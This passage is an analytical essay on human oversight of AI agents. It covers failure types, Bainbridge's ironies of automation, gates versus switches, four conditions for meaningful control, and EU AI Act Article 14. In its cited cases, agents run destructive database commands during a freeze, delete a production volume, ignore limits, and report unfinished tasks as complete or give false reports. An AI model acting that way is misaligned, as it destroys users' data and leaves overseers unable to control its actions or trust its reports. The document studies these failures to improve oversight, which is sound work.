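Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet their requirements. They cite a study in which testers attacked live agents and found 11 kinds of failure, including agents reporting unfinished tasks as complete. If high-risk agents can't meet the requirements, Baum and colleagues would postpone using the agents rather than weaken the requirements. Their paper therefore supports the view that advance control could be meaningful, but gives reasons to think it often isn't yet.

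### Four ways that advance control fails

Baum and colleagues divide the failures of anticipatory oversight into four types by where the link between the person's reasons and the agent's behaviour breaks. The examples in the last column come from earlier cases, and matching them to the types is an interpretation.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Who has to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
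| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The person who wrote it | The traveller didn't mention refunds |
| Translation | The system can't put the agenda into a form the agent can follow | The provider | Replit had no switch for a freeze |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't follow the agenda while it runs | The provider | Lemkin's agent ran a database command during the freeze |
| Inspection | Nobody compares what happened with the agenda, or the records don't allow it | The person, or the provider if the records are to blame | Nobody followed up an agent's note about a temporary size limit in Bun |

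One accident can involve several types of failure. At PocketOS, the written rule didn't cover deleting a volume, which is a failure of specification. The overpowered token was a failure of translation if Railway offered no narrower one. Otherwise, it was another failure of specification. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered a narrower token.

On Baum and colleagues' account, the two sides don't have to settle this before anyone answers to the customers. They reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity in which one party's share shrinks as another's grows. In their view, the person and the provider can each owe a full account of the same harm. They don't say who should pay for it.

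Baum and colleagues respond to the objection that agendas, logs and regular inspections may create an illusion of control, because an organisation can produce all three without changing what its agents do. They concede that their framework can't prevent this, but say it makes the illusion detectable, because a real agenda contains reasons and real inspection looks at patterns across many actions.

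This reply holds for an outside auditor with time to look, but the person under the illusion is in a worse position. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, a clearer display of an agent's work made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted and barely improved accuracy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the most serious form of the illusion, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real power to do so.

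The objection about luck is that the leader's standing depends on whether her agenda happened to cover whatever came up. Baum and colleagues agree that luck remains, but say it now affects whether the agenda anticipated the right things rather than whether the agent acted well. In their view she has to answer for what happened either way, and luck affects only whether she can justify it, excuse it or do neither. That deals with the worry about unfair blame. But if a good outcome depended on her happening to think of the right rule, the system tracked her reasons only as far as her foresight went, and the outcome was partly luck.

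### The case that goals aren't enough

In Hollnagel and colleagues' model of driving, the car and driver together are in control only if they are in control on every level at once. This requirement applies to the pair, so a machine such as cruise control can handle a level for the driver. The model alone therefore doesn't show that a person who only sets goals isn't in control. That would take a further argument about what happens to that person.

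*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, deals mainly with industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skill fades without practice, and people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators are therefore least practiced when they have to take over the hardest problems. Bainbridge also noted that many supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience.

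Baum and Laux (2026) apply this to AI in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. When a person moves from taking part in decisions to supervising them, the mental work changes but doesn't shrink. The supervisor has to stay alert without the involvement that makes it easier to pay attention.

Applied to agents, the argument has three premises. A person needs feedback from the lower layers to know whether her goals are being met and still make sense. If she sets only the goals, she depends on others for that feedback. And she needs knowledge that comes from working at those layers to interpret it. It follows that a person who sets only the goals gradually loses control even of the goals, because she can no longer tell which are realistic or whether the agent has achieved them.

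There is good evidence that people need feedback. The flight crews who got stuck at one layer tended to do worse, and Lemkin lost data after receiving false reports for days. But software that the agent doesn't control can also provide feedback, and so supply some of what a person would have learned by doing the work. Lemkin could press the rollback button himself, Sumner could see which tests failed, and the healthcare operator could open a page in staging.

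The premise about knowledge is harder to assess. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, agent users understood their code less well but were about as good as the other students at predicting how changes would affect the website. The healthcare operator could likewise judge pages on screen but not backups or audits, because judging those required knowing how the platform worked underneath.

Most programmers also can't read the machine instructions that a compiler produces, yet few would say they have lost control of their programs. They don't need to read them because the compiler reliably does what the source code specifies. Ignorance of a lower layer matters more when that layer is less reliable. The cases suggest that agents aren't yet reliable enough for developers to ignore the code the way they ignore machine instructions, at least where errors are serious.

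None of the cases lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's prediction of gradual skill loss. The healthcare study, the longest, covered six months and followed someone who had no coding skills to begin with. Sumner wrote the original Bun by hand, so his success may show how useful an experienced supervisor is but reveal little about supervisors who learn the job with agents.

Bainbridge's argument also counts against one part of anticipatory oversight. An escalation trigger passes a decision, often an unusual one, to someone who hasn't been following the work. If the research leader has left her mail to the agent for a year, she may not know enough about a correspondent to answer a question the agent sends her. The argument applies less to limits that software enforces, such as a rule against forwarding manuscripts, because these don't depend on her being ready to make a decision.

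### Being able to step in

A third position, from Anthropic's February study, is that overseers need to be "in a position to intervene when it matters". On this view, a person doesn't have to work at the lower layers as long as she can intervene there when necessary.

Baum and Laux distinguish a gate from a switch, which helps describe what changes when people stop approving steps. A person is a gate if the system can't produce a result without her contribution, and a switch if the system would go ahead anyway but she can stop or alter it. Many people call these positions "in the loop" and "on the loop". Baum and Laux also divide switches by when the person acts. The examples in the table apply their types to coding agents.

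| Position | Example | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Approving a command in Manual mode | This action |
| Synchronous switch | Following the output and interrupting | This action, if she is quick enough |
| Asynchronous switch | Reading a week's logs and changing the settings | Later actions |
| Anticipatory switch | Writing a deny rule and revising it after a problem | The range of actions open to the agent |

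Baum and Laux would count a developer as synchronous even if she reviews a change a day after the agent wrote it, as long as it hasn't gone live, because she can still prevent its effects. The type also depends on what counts as the process. A developer who types a request and approves nothing else is a gate for the task as a whole, since it wouldn't have started without her, but at most a switch for each command.

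Being a gate doesn't by itself make someone an overseer. Baum and Laux say an overseer must be prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, to substantially reduce the risks. All 1,053 testers in the permission study were gates for the planted command, but only the 143 who refused it prevented anything. Baum and Laux's distinction therefore supports Anthropic's view that an attentive person with an interrupt key may have more control than an inattentive one who approves every step.

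Anthropic's claim still assumes that the person will notice when it matters and intervene in time. The interruption data can't show whether anyone watches the longest runs, and neither the sleeping owner of the mail agent nor PocketOS's founder had a real chance to step in. The ability to intervene is enough when work unfolds slowly or can be undone, but not in cases like these.

Anthropic's full position demands more than the slogan suggests. It asks developers to give users trustworthy information about what agents are doing and simple ways to redirect them, and to train models to recognise their own uncertainty. It expects mandatory approval of every action to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a product that works better with fewer interruptions, but the results on inattentive approval support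 it.

Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to oversee, because people can test, compare and review it before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. The Chicago traveller could check the price at once, but to know whether the agent had chosen well, she would have had to look up other fares and their terms, which is most of the work of booking a trip.

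### Four conditions for control through goals

The arguments and cases support four conditions under which a person who directs an agent mainly by setting goals has meaningful control. The list is a synthesis and does not appear in this form in any of the cited works.

1. The goals and limits bind the lower layers, so that the agent's behaviour would change if they did.
2. Feedback about the work reaches the person in time for her to prevent or undo the harm.
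3. She can understand the feedback well enough to tell whether the work serves her reasons, including those she didn't write down.
4. She can change or stop the work, and doing so has an effect.

The requirement that a person's instructions bind the agent comes from reasons-tracking, and the agent that ignored Lemkin's freeze shows what happens without it. The cognitive-systems argument is right that the person needs timely feedback, even if she need not collect it herself. The requirement that she have enough understanding comes from tracing and from Bainbridge. Anthropic's view centers on her power to change or stop the work, without which she could only watch the damage, however well informed she was.

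Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a related list of what a person needs to reduce risk. She must have the causal power to make a difference, know enough about the situation, have control over her own actions, and intend to do the job properly. Causal power corresponds roughly to binding goals and the ability to stop, and knowledge to feedback and understanding. They also point out that a task can be so dull that anyone would lose concentration, which would undermine self-control. This matters for the feedback condition because someone who has stopped reading will miss warnings.

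The four conditions deliberately leave out good intentions. An overseer who wants the wrong thing fails at overseeing, but she may still be in control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of an unlawful officer shows.

The table applies the conditions to five cases. The judgements are rough, and someone who defined a task's boundaries in another way could judge the cases differently.

| Case | Goals bind | Feedback in time | Person understands it | Person can change or stop |
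|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | Mostly, through tests and the compiler | Yes, for most problems | Yes, from knowing the original | Yes |
| Healthcare platform | Partly; an automatic repair disrupted work | For pages on screen, but not for backups | For pages on screen | Yes, for changes to the code |
| Lemkin's app on Replit | No | About ignored freezes, but not about the deletion | Partly; he didn't know the database was shared | Yes, by leaving, but not during the deletion |
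| Chicago booking | For the budget | No, for the refund terms | Yes, once she knew the terms | Only by refusing a payment |
| Billing fix under auto-approve | Partly; the limit was only text | Yes, if she reviews before release | Only if she knows the invoice rules | Yes, through version control |

As the healthcare row shows, one person can have meaningful control of one part of a system but not another. Asking whether the operator controlled the agents is likely to get a misleading answer unless the question specifies an outcome.

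The billing fix comes closest to showing that control over goals can be enough. The developer writes a request, leaves, and judges the result when she returns, so she acts only at the targeting layer. If the change hasn't gone live and she can read or test it well enough and discard it, her final judgement can satisfy the last three conditions. It can also make up for a limit that the agent ignored, because she can reject the work before anyone depends on it. Control over goals and acceptance is then enough for practical purposes.

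This covers much everyday coding, but not an agent that sends messages, spends money or works on live data, because the harm may be done before she returns. In those cases, software-enforced limits, such as Replit's read replica, can reduce the need for her to watch. They don't help if the goal itself is wrong, since software would enforce a bad limit as firmly as a good one.

The conditions also depend on a person using them. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer by Passi and Singh based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, examines steering an agent in advance, monitoring it in real time and auditing it afterwards. They find all three necessary but limited. That fits the comparison here, except perhaps for small tasks that a person can undo, where skipping the monitoring does little harm.

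People other than the user may do some of the monitoring. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single results from systemic oversight, which looks for problems across many uses of a system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is systemic, since no individual user could have made it. It can improve later versions of the product, but it doesn't help a user whose files the agent deletes today.

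### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns a similar idea into a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and halt it with a "stop" button or similar control. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

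A person who only wrote goals wouldn't satisfy this list, which also covers monitoring and stopping. Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14, because readable records help people monitor an agent and escalation triggers help them intervene. Their comparison leaves out the requirement about relying too much on the system, even though the permission study suggests that human overseers are weakest there. They also leave open whether writing a detailed agenda could modify the system so substantially that the organisation takes on a provider's legal duties.

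Baum and Laux think that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's older data protection law. Article 22 concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" and seems to call for a gate. A person who approves everything without looking could satisfy a literal reading of it, but not Article 14, which requires the oversight to be effective.

Most coding agents probably fall outside Article 14. The high-risk category covers AI used in listed areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Fixing a billing test or booking a flight isn't on the list. Classification depends more on the use than on the technology, so the research leader's secretary agent is probably not high-risk when it arranges meetings but might become so if she had it rank job applicants.

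The duties also don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even after those dates, Article 14 would probably not cover agents like those that deleted Lemkin's and Crane's databases, because neither was doing work on the high-risk list.
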